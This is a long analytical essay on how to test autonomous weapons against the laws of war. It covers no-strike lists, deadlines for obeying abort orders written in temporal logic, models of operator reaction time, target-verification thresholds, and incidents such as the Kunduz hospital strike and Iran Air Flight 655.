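1. Intelligence agencies, other government departments and allies report protected places. The Joint Chiefs warn regional commands to expect reports by phone, fax, e-mail and personal visit.
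2. Analysts enter each place in a central database with an identification number, a code for its function, the coordinates of its centre and the corner points of its outline.
3. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the checking of entries. Typical errors include one place with several numbers, a name attached to the wrong number and a wrong function code. A command may list an unverified place at once if it is in danger.
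4. Staff compare the no-strike list with the list of targets, to make sure that nothing is on both by mistake. The regional commander approves the list.
5. The command distributes the list to every level below it, through the database where units have access and by e-mail or other means where they do not.

Staff must check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. The Joint Chiefs set no interval for updating the list, but they ask for updates at a rate that suits the pace of operations and warn that delay increases the risk of harm.

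A requirement built from a no-strike list depends on the accuracy of the list's coordinates. The Joint Chiefs do not consider coordinates derived from images with a resolution of five or ten metres accurate enough for automated tools. If a hospital is plotted 40 metres from its true position, the margin can be wrong by up to 40 metres.

A larger issue is that the lists can leave out civilian sites. The Joint Chiefs place sites in two categories. The more sensitive one includes hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams, and the other includes homes, markets, power stations and food stores. Every command must build its list around a core set of function codes, which covers medical sites, schools and dams but not homes or markets. Commands can add these, but a search that uses only the core list will not report a strike on a block of flats. A list of places also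 does not cover a civilian walking down a road.

### How a site loses its protection

A civilian site can become a lawful target. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a school where fighters store weapons. Hospitals and ambulances normally lose their protection only after the other side has ignored a warning that set a reasonable time limit.

The Joint Chiefs call a site dual-use when it serves both military and civilian purposes, as a power station does when it supplies an army and a city. The commander decides which function predominates and whether the site has lost its protection, and the rules of engagement determine whether the force may strike it. Civilians inside still count as civilians in the casualty estimate.

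To change a site's status, staff add a second function code that marks it as hostile and move it from the no-strike list to a target list, recording the time and the reason. Only the regional commander or someone the commander designates may order the change, unless a higher authority decides otherwise. Forces may attack a site without first moving it to a target list only if intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the site.

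Testers can represent most of this by storing the status of every site over time:

□(effects within s of site i → site i is unprotected at that moment)

The scenario then contains the commander's decision as a timed event, such as "protection ends at 10:00". The exceptions are harder to test, because a simulator can record shots fired from a building, but whether intelligence "confirms" military use is a judgment about evidence. A weapon that applied the exceptions itself would also be making a decision that a senior commander normally makes. The Joint Chiefs wrote the procedure for people, and it does not settle whether software may use the same exceptions.

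A cautious tester could leave out the exceptions to the no-strike list and count every strike on a listed site as a failure unless a commander had released the site. This definition would flag some attacks that a human crew could lawfully make, but one that included the exceptions might fail to catch a weapon that applied them too readily.

### Ignoring the list and obeying a wrong one

A weapon can hit a hospital because its software failed to apply the no-strike list, or because the software correctly applied a list that was wrong. Engineers have to repair the software in the first case, and the command has to correct its data in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the simulator needs both the list on board the weapon and the true set of protected sites in the simulated world.

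| Strike near a site on the weapon's copy | Strike near a truly protected site | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The weapon ignored a correct entry |
| No | Yes | The weapon obeyed a wrong list |
| Yes | No | The weapon ignored an outdated entry |

No protected person is harmed in the last case, but it reveals the same software defect as the first. A tester who checked only the true sites would miss it.

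An error in a no-strike list can lead to an attack on a protected building. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. None of the databases they used to check targets had the embassy's correct location, although it had moved there about three years earlier. A weapon programmed to follow those databases would have bombed the building while recording that the embassy was a safe distance away.

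In October 2015, a US gunship with a human crew fired for about half an hour on a trauma centre in Kunduz, Afghanistan, although the hospital was on the no-strike list. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, put the number of dead at 42. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that November that the military had found the crew took off early, without the usual briefing or the no-strike charts. They had orders to attack a different building, which Taliban fighters had occupied. After the aircraft moved away from what the crew took for a missile, its targeting system pointed to an open field, and the crew chose the nearest large building because it resembled the description of the target.

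One minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters the building's coordinates, which were those of the hospital. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match.

A program comparing the two sets of coordinates would have found a distance of about zero. If it had checked the coordinates given in the original order instead, it would have examined a different building and raised no alarm. An automatic check therefore has to use the weapon's actual aim point.

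A search can include errors in the no-strike list among its disturbances, for example by shifting a site, deleting it or delaying an update. Without limits this is pointless, because the algorithm will simply delete a hospital from the list and the weapon will strike it. Adaptive stress testing would favour likely errors over unlikely ones, but it requires estimates of how often each kind occurs, and few testers will have reliable figures before a war starts.

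Testers can calculate how large an error in a site's listed position the weapon tolerates. Suppose the weapon never aims within 500 metres of a listed site, lands up to 150 metres from its aim point and has effects that reach 100 metres. Its effects then stay off the real site as long as the listed position is wrong by less than 500 − 150 − 100 = 250 metres. A simulation can check whether the software keeps its aim points at least 500 metres from listed sites. No stand-off distance protects a site that is missing from the list.

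### Limits in the ICRC and UN texts

Commanders choose these limits today, but governments are discussing whether international rules should require them. In its position paper, the ICRC asks for a treaty that limits the duration and geographic scope of an autonomous weapon's operation and the number of engagements it can undertake, but gives no figures. It also wants such weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where no civilians are present. It argues that the larger the area and the longer the operation, the more likely circumstances are to change after activation and invalidate the user's legal assessment.

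The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In 2023 the convention's expert group called for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's provisional draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), repeats these limits and adds a limit on the number of engagements and a "defined perimeter". It uses "should" for all of them.

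Italy's disarmament mission (2026) reported that the group concluded its work on 4 September 2026 by agreeing on basic elements for a possible instrument. The ICRC (2026) had wanted more. Its working paper for that last session argued for keeping the existing elements and adding two: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to a UN transcript.

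In November the treaty's review conference gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Swiss broadcasting reports cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

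Some of the proposed limits are much closer to a testable requirement than others:

| Proposed limit | What someone must still decide | Can a program then check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defined perimeter | The outline, and whether it applies to impacts or effects | Yes, by signed distance |
| Duration | The number of hours, and the events that start and end the period | Yes, by subtraction |
| Number of engagements | The maximum, and what counts as one engagement | Yes, by counting |
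| Types of target | A list of types | Yes, if the simulator labels every object |
| No civilians present | How near, and at what moment | Partly, since the user could not know everything the simulator records |
| Effects that users can "adequately" anticipate | What is adequate | No |

A limit on the number of engagements requires a definition of one engagement. The ICRC treats several simultaneous strikes on one object as a single attack. Three missiles fired together at one radar would therefore count as one engagement, but as three if testers counted launches. Under a limit of two, the system would pass by the first count and fail by the second. The margin to the limit also changes only in whole steps, so it is less useful for guiding a search than a distance is.

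None of the texts sets a maximum area or duration. A perimeter of 10,000 square kilometres is still a defined perimeter, so a weapon that stayed inside it for a month would pass the test. Simulation can help in choosing limits. Testers could run the same weapon in areas of several sizes and for several periods, and count how often a civilian vehicle triggers a strike. If two civilian vehicles enter an area per hour, a six-hour operation exposes about twelve of them and a one-hour operation about two. The simulation cannot determine how many wrong strikes would be too many.

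Negotiators have set exact limits for other weapons. The ICRC regards mines triggered by their victims as rudimentary autonomous weapons and points to the existing mine rules as a possible baseline. Under the 1996 version of the convention's mines protocol, at most one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Because these limits apply to rates, one mine still live on day 31 breaks no rule, and engineers have to test a large random sample rather than search for a single counterexample.

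## Time for a human to stop an attack

Commanders set a geofence and an engagement window before launch, so neither helps if a school bus pulls up beside the target while the weapon is diving. A person then has to call off the attack. Some loitering munitions have a "wave-off" control for this.

A human may be unable to stop an attack for three reasons. The weapon may continue after it is ordered to stop, the operator may learn of the attack too late to send the order, or the radio link may fail so that the order never arrives. Testers need a separate requirement for each, because a weapon can meet any two and still fail the third.

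### Requirements with deadlines

Stopping takes time, and the requirement to obey an abort order has to allow for it. Suppose the order takes 2 seconds to cross the radio link, the weapon's software takes 0.5 seconds to process it, and the weapon takes 4 seconds to steer clear of the target. The weapon then needs 6.5 seconds, and the requirement reads:

□(abort → □[6.5,∞) ¬impact)

Here "abort" is true at the moment the operator sends the order. The weapon must not hit the target 6.5 seconds or more after that moment. An impact 5 seconds after the order does not violate the requirement, because the order came too late.

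The ban on attacking after an order to stop has no time limit because the weapon might attack again. For example, it could steer away, climb, pick out the same lorry and destroy it 40 seconds after the order. A formula that covered only the first ten seconds would pass that run. If the operator may authorise the attack again, the ban should end when they do.

Whoever writes the requirement has to set a maximum stopping time separately, rather than copy the 6.5 seconds from the weapon's own performance. Otherwise, a weapon that needed 30 seconds to steer clear would satisfy a formula that used 30 seconds, although its operator could hardly ever stop it.

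The requirement on notice looks back from the impact:

□(impact → once[N,∞) notice)

"Once" is the past-time counterpart of "eventually" and means that something was true at an earlier moment. The operator must have received notice of this attack at least N seconds before impact. Notice about a different target does not count.

For a broken link, testers might write:

□(□[0,5] ¬link → ◇[5,15] safe)

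If the link stays down for five seconds, the weapon must reach a safe state within the next ten seconds. The five-second wait keeps brief dropouts from ending a mission. The requirement still needs a list of safe states, such as circling in a holding area, flying home or disarming.

It is hard to decide what the weapon should do if the link fails during an attack, because an enemy with a jammer could defeat it if it breaks off, or prevent the operator from stopping it if it carries on. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes dependence on a continuous link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, most of which fall or drift off course without it. It proposes that the weapon find and strike targets by itself, but the operator then cannot intervene once the link is lost. A compromise is to let the weapon finish only attacks the operator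 had already approved.

Testers also need to record separately when an abort order is sent and when the weapon receives it. If the link fails before the order arrives and the attack continues, the weapon violates a requirement to stop after an order is sent, but not a requirement to stop after one is received. The first requirement tests the whole system, while the second tests only the weapon's software.

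### The time budget

Suppose the operator needs 12 seconds to look at the target and decide. Counting back from the impact gives the latest time at which each step can happen:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 18.5 | The notice appears on the operator's screen |
| 6.5 | The operator sends the abort order |
| 4.5 | The order reaches the weapon |
| 4 | The weapon starts to steer away |
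| 0 | The weapon is clear of the target |

Now suppose the rules of engagement require 15 seconds' notice and the weapon gives exactly that. The operator sends the order 3 seconds before impact, and it arrives with 1 second left. The software finishes processing it half a second later, and the weapon hits the target 3.5 seconds before it could have steered clear.

This run satisfies the notice requirement, because notice came 15 seconds ahead. It also satisfies the abort requirement, because the operator sent the order less than 6.5 seconds before the impact. A checking program would therefore report two passes for an attack that the operator had no real chance to stop. Testers can prevent this by calculating N from the other figures:

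N = 12 + 2 + 0.5 + 4 = 18.5 seconds

The required notice also depends on where testers measure it. If the weapon sends its notice over the same radio link, the notice takes another 2 seconds to reach the screen, so the weapon has to send it 20.5 seconds before impact.

Some weapons cannot give the operator that much time. At 100 metres per second, a weapon covers 1,850 metres in 18.5 seconds, so it would have to pick its target from at least that far away. If its camera can recognise a vehicle only within 1,000 metres, the operator gets 10 seconds at most. Designers could make the weapon circle while the operator checks the target, but this gives the target time to drive away and the enemy time to shoot the weapon down.

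Giving an operator long notice is even harder in missile defence. A missile flying at 700 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in under 30 seconds, so a ship that waited 18.5 seconds for an operator's judgment would have little time left to shoot it down.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons does not specify how much notice a human must have to stop an attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation, notes that the 2023 revision again leaves that phrase undefined.

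Other provisions are closer to testable requirements:

- A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator.
- The controls must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- To count as "operator-supervised", a weapon must let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even after a fault.

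Testers can turn the first provision into formulas once a commander has set the limits. Under this provision, a weapon that cannot reach its operator must end any engagement that goes beyond those limits, because it cannot obtain further input. It does not have to stop while it is still within them. The second provision sets no time limit for switching off to take effect, and in the third someone has to decide what "unacceptable" means.

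The department does not require an operator to supervise every autonomous weapon. Senior officials normally review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but the department exempts some operator-supervised weapons, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks.

China suggested a very different test in 2018, when it listed "impossibility for termination" among the basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the US military lawyers Cherry and Johnson, criticises the Chinese criteria as far too narrow. The time budget supports this criticism, because the weapon that gives 15 seconds' notice has a working abort control and so would not meet China's criterion, even though its operator could not have stopped the attack.

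As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump ordered a new update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has met it.

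The order also calls for "controllability", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". This definition, too, sets no time limit. Congress may add its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment. But the bill does not detail what that judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

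A change in targeting doctrine may matter more for the time a human has to stop an attack. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the operator only monitors the weapon and can veto an attack, responding too slowly lets the attack happen, whereas a weapon that needs approval would wait.

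### Time robustness

The ordinary robustness margin does little to guide a search involving deadlines. A notice has either arrived or not, so testers usually record it as 1 or −1. Every attack with timely notice then has a margin of 1, whether the notice came a minute or a tenth of a second before the deadline.

Time robustness measures how early or late an event occurs relative to its deadline. Suppose the requirement is at least 18.5 seconds' notice and three runs give 24, 19 and 15 seconds. Their time margins are 5.5, 0.5 and −3.5 seconds. The first two runs pass, but the second is closer to failing, so a search can continue from it, perhaps with thicker smoke or a stronger tailwind.

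Testers can calculate this margin directly by subtracting one recorded time from another. They can also build it into the logic, as Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, did. One of their examples is a car whose airbag must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking:

□(heavy braking → ◇[0,10] airbag)

This formula gives the same margin to an airbag that opens after 1 millisecond and one that opens after 9.99. Akazaki and Hasuo replace "eventually" with an averaged version, which in effect checks whether the airbag has opened by each moment from 0 to 10 milliseconds and averages the results. If the airbag signal jumps from −1 to 1, the fast airbag scores 0.9 and the slow one 0.001.

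The ordinary and averaged formulas were compared on models that came mostly from the car industry. For some types of requirement, searches using the averaged formula found counterexamples several times faster, and in a few cases they succeeded where searches using the ordinary formula failed. None of the models was of a weapon, but the requirement to obey an abort order has the same structure, since a weapon must begin to steer away within a fixed time of receiving the order.

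Akazaki and Hasuo also describe a formula that gives full credit before a deadline and less credit during a grace period after it. Testers should use it with care here because a run still passes if the event happens during the grace period. Adding three seconds of grace to a notice rule therefore makes the deadline three seconds later.

### Runs in which nobody aborts

Suppose testers simulate 1,000 missions and no operator sends an abort order. All 1,000 pass vacuously, because "A implies B" means "not A, or B" in this logic, and A, the abort order, never happened. The results would be the same if the weapon had no abort function.

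Testers have to send abort orders themselves to test this function. Sending the orders at random times wastes most of the runs. If a mission lasts 600 seconds and includes one 15-second dive, about 25 of 1,000 randomly timed orders will arrive during the dive, and only about 14 of those will leave the weapon the 6.5 seconds it needs to abort. A weapon that failed to carry out one in ten such orders would still have about a 23% chance of carrying out all 14.

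A more efficient method uses each mission twice:

1. The testers run the mission without an abort order and note when the weapon hits its target.
2. They run it again with the same random seeds, so that everything happens in the same way up to the order.
3. They send the order 6.6, 7 or 8 seconds before the time of the original impact, when the weapon has just enough time to obey.

The run without an abort order also shows that the weapon would have attacked. Without that run, testers might credit the abort function when the weapon had broken off the attack for another reason, such as losing sight of the target.

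A search can treat the timing of the order to stop as one of its disturbances, and the same approach works for the other two requirements. To test the lost-link rule, testers cut the link at a chosen moment, and to test the notice requirement, they place a target where the weapon will attack it. They should report how many tests the weapon passed and how often each condition arose.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure, but an order to stop the attack has no natural probability when the testers insert it. The test shows how the weapon behaves if someone tries to stop it, but doesn't estimate how often that will happen.

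### Models of the operator

The 12 seconds in the time budget is an assumption about human performance. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn that testers cannot infer human oversight from the presence of an operator. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that AI agents can make it harder for operators to understand what a system is doing and leave them less time to intervene. They did not assess whether operators can supervise such systems, because the necessary experiments on people were outside the scope of their review.

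Studies in other fields show that people's response times vary widely. The ergonomics researchers Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. Judging whether a lorry is a lawful target is a different task and may well take longer.

People also check less when a machine usually gets things right. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it noticed the problem about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Trained operators may do better than students, but investigators cited too much trust in automation after US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

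The choice of operator model can reverse the verdict on a weapon. With 15 seconds' notice and 6.5 seconds needed to stop, the operator has 8.5 seconds:

| Assumed operator | Time taken to send the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts as fast as the simulated pilots in the ACAS X study | 5 s | Attack stopped with 3.5 s to spare |
| Studies the image first | 12 s | Order 3.5 s too late |
| Finishes another task for 6 s, then reacts in 5 s | 11 s | Order 2.5 s too late |
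| Trusts the weapon and does not check | No order | Target hit, and the abort requirement passes vacuously |

The weapon is the same in all four rows. If testers looked only at the abort requirement, the weapon would have a perfect record with the operator who never checks.

A single figure also leaves out the variation between people. If the median judgment takes 12 seconds, half of all judgments take longer, and 18.5 seconds' notice will be too short for them. An operator who supervises several weapons needs more notice. If four weapons send notices at the same moment and the operator spends 12 seconds on each, the last order goes out after 48 seconds, so the fourth weapon has to give 54.5 seconds' notice. A weapon that meets its deadline by sending notices about every vehicle it detects will lengthen this queue.

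Testers could let the search choose the operator's delay, but they would need to know how likely each delay is, as they would with errors in a no-strike list. They can learn this only by timing trained people on realistic images.

Alternatively, they can leave the operator out of the simulation and require a minimum window for judgment:

□(impact → time since notice − 6.5 > W)

W would be measured in experiments, for example as the time within which 95% of trained operators reach the right decision. If W is 20 seconds, operators need more than 26.5 seconds' notice before impact. The formula tests whether the weapon leaves enough time, but the experiments have to show whether operators use that time to check the target.

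## Knowing who was a civilian or a threat in a simulated engagement

A weapon or its operator can check a target carefully and still be wrong, or check it carelessly and turn out to be right. That gives four cases:

| | The weapon hits a lawful target | The weapon hits a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate verification | No failure | Outcome failure |
| Inadequate verification | Decision failure | Outcome failure and decision failure |

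Testers judge an outcome failure against ground truth and a decision failure against the information available at the time, so each needs its own formula.

### A formula for each failure

The outcome requirement uses a label that the simulator stores:

□(impact on i → lawful(i))

Here lawful(i) is true when the law permits an attack on object i at that moment. The decision requirement uses only what the weapon knew or could reasonably have found out:

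□(attack on i → e(i) ≥ θ ∧ checked(i))

The term e(i) is the strength of the evidence that i is a lawful target, from 0 to 1, and θ is the required level. The term checked(i) is true if the weapon has made every feasible check, such as viewing i from a second angle.

Suppose a weapon hunts rocket launchers mounted on lorries, θ is 0.9, and the weapon makes every feasible check in both of these runs:

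| Run | Object attacked | Evidence | Outcome requirement | Decision requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A lorry carrying drainage pipes under a tarpaulin | 0.96 | Fail | Pass, by 0.06 |
| B | A rocket launcher | 0.60 | Pass | Fail, by 0.30 |

A tester who used only the outcome requirement would report run A and overlook run B, even though run B shows the worse behavior. If the evidence scores are accurate, about four in ten attacks made at a score of 0.60 hit the wrong object, compared with one in 25 at 0.96.

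The weapon's own confidence cannot serve as e(i), because a weapon that scored every object at 0.99 would always pass. Testers have to estimate the evidence independently, and their estimate depends on the surroundings as well as the image. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 2% of ordinary lorries for launchers. In an area with 10 launchers and 100 lorries, it correctly reports about 9.5 launchers and wrongly reports 2 lorries, so about 83% of its reports are right. In an area with one launcher and 100 lorries, only about 32% are right. The same image could therefore justify an attack in the first area but not in the second.

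Lawyers have their own reasons for distinguishing the two failures. Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, criticises investigators who infer a breach of the law from the results of an attack. Civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach, since the law requires only feasible precautions. For example, he objects that a 2009 UN report on Gaza judged attacks on police stations disproportionate based on the number of civilians killed. He also grants that outside reviewers often have to rely on circumstantial evidence, because armed forces keep their records secret.

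A simulator removes that obstacle because the trace can store all the information the weapon had, but reviewers may still disagree about how to judge it. In 2007 Dutch forces bombed a walled compound during a battle at Chora in Afghanistan. As Nasu recounts, a court in The Hague later found the bombing indiscriminate because the data would not have led a reasonable commander to class the compound as a military objective. A joint investigation by the UN mission and Afghanistan's human rights commission had found no violation, although its reasoning concerned proportionality.

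Nasu accepts that a repeated pattern, such as attacks without reconnaissance, can be evidence of a failure to take care. Simulation is well suited to finding such patterns. If a weapon hits a civilian lorry in 50 of 1,000 simulated missions, a commander who knows that result and uses the weapon in similar conditions can hardly claim that the next such hit was unforeseeable. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against military vehicles when the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Outcome failures recorded in testing can therefore be evidence of a decision failure in the field.

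### The label "civilian"

Scenario designers usually give each simulated figure a label, such as "civilian" or "fighter", which stays the same for the whole run. Under the law, however, a civilian's protection depends partly on conduct, because civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he steals them to sell, but he may be attacked during the theft if he steals them to help the enemy. A simulator could record the same movements in both cases.

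Testers can replace the fixed label with one that changes over time, but then they must decide when participation starts and ends. Suppose a farmer takes a mine from his shed at 05:00, buries it in a road between 05:50 and 06:10, gets home at 06:40 and starts ploughing.

| Reading of the rule | When he may be attacked | Strike at 06:25 | Strike at 07:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hostile act itself counts | 05:50 to 06:10 | Failure | Failure |
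| Preparation and travel also count, as in guidance that the Red Cross published in 2009 | 05:00 to 06:40 | Pass | Failure |
| A person who takes part repeatedly stays a target until he stops for good, as in the US law of war manual | Throughout, if he often lays mines | Pass | Pass |

The trace is identical in all three rows, so the verdict depends on which country's interpretation of the law the label follows. The last reading also depends on whether the farmer laid mines on days before the run.

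The law also requires treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A label leaves no doubt about a person's status, so this rule doesn't apply to the outcome requirement. It belongs in the decision requirement, where θ sets how much doubt should stop an attack.

### The label "hostile"

Armed forces may also fire on someone who shows hostile intent, which US rules of engagement define as the threat of imminent use of force. In a simulator, the scenario designer scripts the intent, for instance by programming a pilot to attack a ship at a set time. A real crew has to infer it from the aircraft's speed, course and response to warnings.

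Suppose a tester writes two runs in which an aircraft flies the same path towards a ship and ignores the same warnings. In one run the pilot is about to attack, and in the other his radio is broken. A weapon that receives identical data in both runs must act the same way in both, so it either attacks an innocent pilot or lets the attacker through. Better software cannot prevent this. A search that relied only on the pilot's scripted label would report such cases as defects, although they show only that the evidence was insufficient. Testers can still learn what the weapon does when the data are ambiguous, and whether it first seeks more information.

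Surrender raises the same difficulty. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look, to a sensor, much like one preparing to shoulder it. A white flag can also be ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A scenario author who scripts "surrenders at 40 seconds" also has to specify when an observer could have recognised the surrender.

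### What target verification demands of a weapon

The 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four elements, which testers can examine separately:

| Element | Example for the launcher hunter | What testers can check |
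|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Photograph the vehicle from two angles | Whether the weapon did so |
| Assess its reliability | Score the match with a stored target profile | Whether matches scored at 0.9 are right nine times in ten |
| Characterise the target legally | Decide that this type of launcher is a military objective | Whether a person approved the profile before launch |
| Individuate the target | Confirm that the vehicle about to be hit is the one the weapon checked | Whether the weapon lost sight of it in between |

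Weapons differ in how much identification and tracking they must do. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, compares radar emissions with a stored library and dives on a match. The emission marks the object as a hostile radar, and the weapon strikes on confirmation, so it needs to do little tracking. Sari contrasts it with a hypothetical use of a bomb modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250, which recognises targets in camera images. Such a weapon relies on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and it has to follow the chosen vehicle until impact. If it could also adjust its own target profiles or thresholds in flight, it might start to redefine what counts as a lawful target. Testers can check for this by requiring that neither changes after launch.

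The law sets no agreed value for θ. Sari reports a wide range of national and expert positions:

- The Red Cross commentary on the treaty requires attackers to seek more information even when there is only slight doubt.
- France and Spain require reasonable certainty.
- Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful.
- The United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial.
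- The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation.

Norway's standard converts into a number, so the attack in run B, at 0.60, would meet it. The same attack would fail the Red Cross test. For the other standards, someone would have to choose a figure. Sari thinks it is misguided to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk from a mistake. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff leave each command to set its own requirements for positive identification, the degree of certainty required that an object is a lawful target. Testers without a figure from a commander can run the search at several thresholds and report the failures found at each.

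The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether a machine may apply such a threshold. The ICRC holds that a person's status cannot be reduced to numbers in a target profile, and it leaves that judgment to people when they activate the weapon. Sari replies that the duty to verify targets concerns the specific object under attack, and at activation nobody yet knows which object that will be. Sari adds that if only humans could verify targets, and only before launch, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reach a similar conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari concludes that machines may do part of the legal assessment if they do it well enough, and that a weapon gives effect to the presumption of civilian status when it holds fire below the threshold.

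The ICRC could answer that, as Sari notes, the drafters of the treaty rejected an absolute duty to get the target right. A user who sends a weapon against warships in waters without civilian ships may therefore have done everything feasible before launch, even without knowing which warship it will hit. This answer is weaker if the weapon can keep checking its target after launch, because the duty to do everything feasible continues until the attack.

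Testers would look for decision failures at different moments under the two positions. On the ICRC's view, when the weapon hits a civilian bus in a simulated run, the decision to activate it counts as a failure if the user could reasonably have foreseen the hit. On Sari's view, testers must also judge the evidence the weapon had when it chose the bus. Sari accepts that, all else being equal, people must check targets when they can feasibly do so with greater confidence than the weapon, so testers should give trained crews the same sensor data and compare their decisions with the weapon's.

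### Perception logics

Much of this checking depends on a detector, software that marks the objects in each camera image and gives each one a class, a confidence score and an identity number. Signal temporal logic is awkward for describing the detector's output, because it works on a fixed set of signals while the number of objects changes from image to image. Perception logics add terms such as "every object in this image", "its class" and "its confidence".

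In 2018, Adel Dokhanchi, Georgios Fainekos and colleagues published timed quality temporal logic, a formal language for writing requirements for perception systems. A typical requirement for a driverless car is that if the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, its confidence must stay above 0.6 for the next five images. Fainekos and others later developed spatio-temporal perception logic, which can also refer to the position and overlap of objects. Testers can use it to require that a vehicle never disappears from the middle of an image unless something is in front of it.

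For the launcher hunter, testers could write:

□(attack on i → historically[0,3] (class(i) = launcher ∧ conf(i) > 0.8))

"Historically" is the past-time counterpart of "always", so the detector must have called the object a launcher, with a confidence above 0.8, throughout the three seconds before the attack. Suppose it gives these reports and the weapon attacks at 3 seconds:

| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
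|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Launcher | Launcher | Lorry | Launcher |
| Confidence | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

This run fails the requirement above because of the report at 2 seconds, but it would pass a rule that looked only at the moment of attack.

Testers also need a requirement for the identity numbers that the detector gives to objects. If a launcher and a bus pass under a bridge together, the detector may give the launcher's number to the bus when they come out. The weapon then destroys the bus based on checks it made on the launcher. Sari notes that Norway's military manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. Testers can similarly require that a weapon attack only objects it has tracked without a gap since their last full check.

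Engineers can apply some perception requirements to real flight video without labelling every object, since a detector that keeps switching its label for an object between "launcher" and "lorry" is suspect whatever the object is. But these requirements test only consistency, so a detector that calls a bus a launcher for three seconds with 0.95 confidence meets them. Testers need the simulator's ground truth to catch the error.

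### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

A tester would have labelled the aircraft "civilian, no hostile intent", and by that label the attack is an outcome failure. The crew had this evidence:

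| Evidence | What the crew concluded | What was so |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | The aircraft was descending towards the ship | It was climbing, and the ship's own system recorded the climb |
| Transponder reply | The aircraft was military | It was sending a civilian code |
| Radio | It was ignoring warnings | Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that it could not receive |
| Timetable | No airliner was due | The flight had left about half an hour late |

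Whether this was also a decision failure depends on which information the decision is judged against. The captain, Will Rogers, acted on spoken reports that the aircraft was descending, while the ship's computer held data showing that it was climbing. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" had led crew members to unconsciously fit the data to the attack they expected. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, judged that the captain had acted reasonably. The decision might pass a requirement evaluated on what the captain heard, but it would be much more likely to fail one evaluated on what the ship had recorded.

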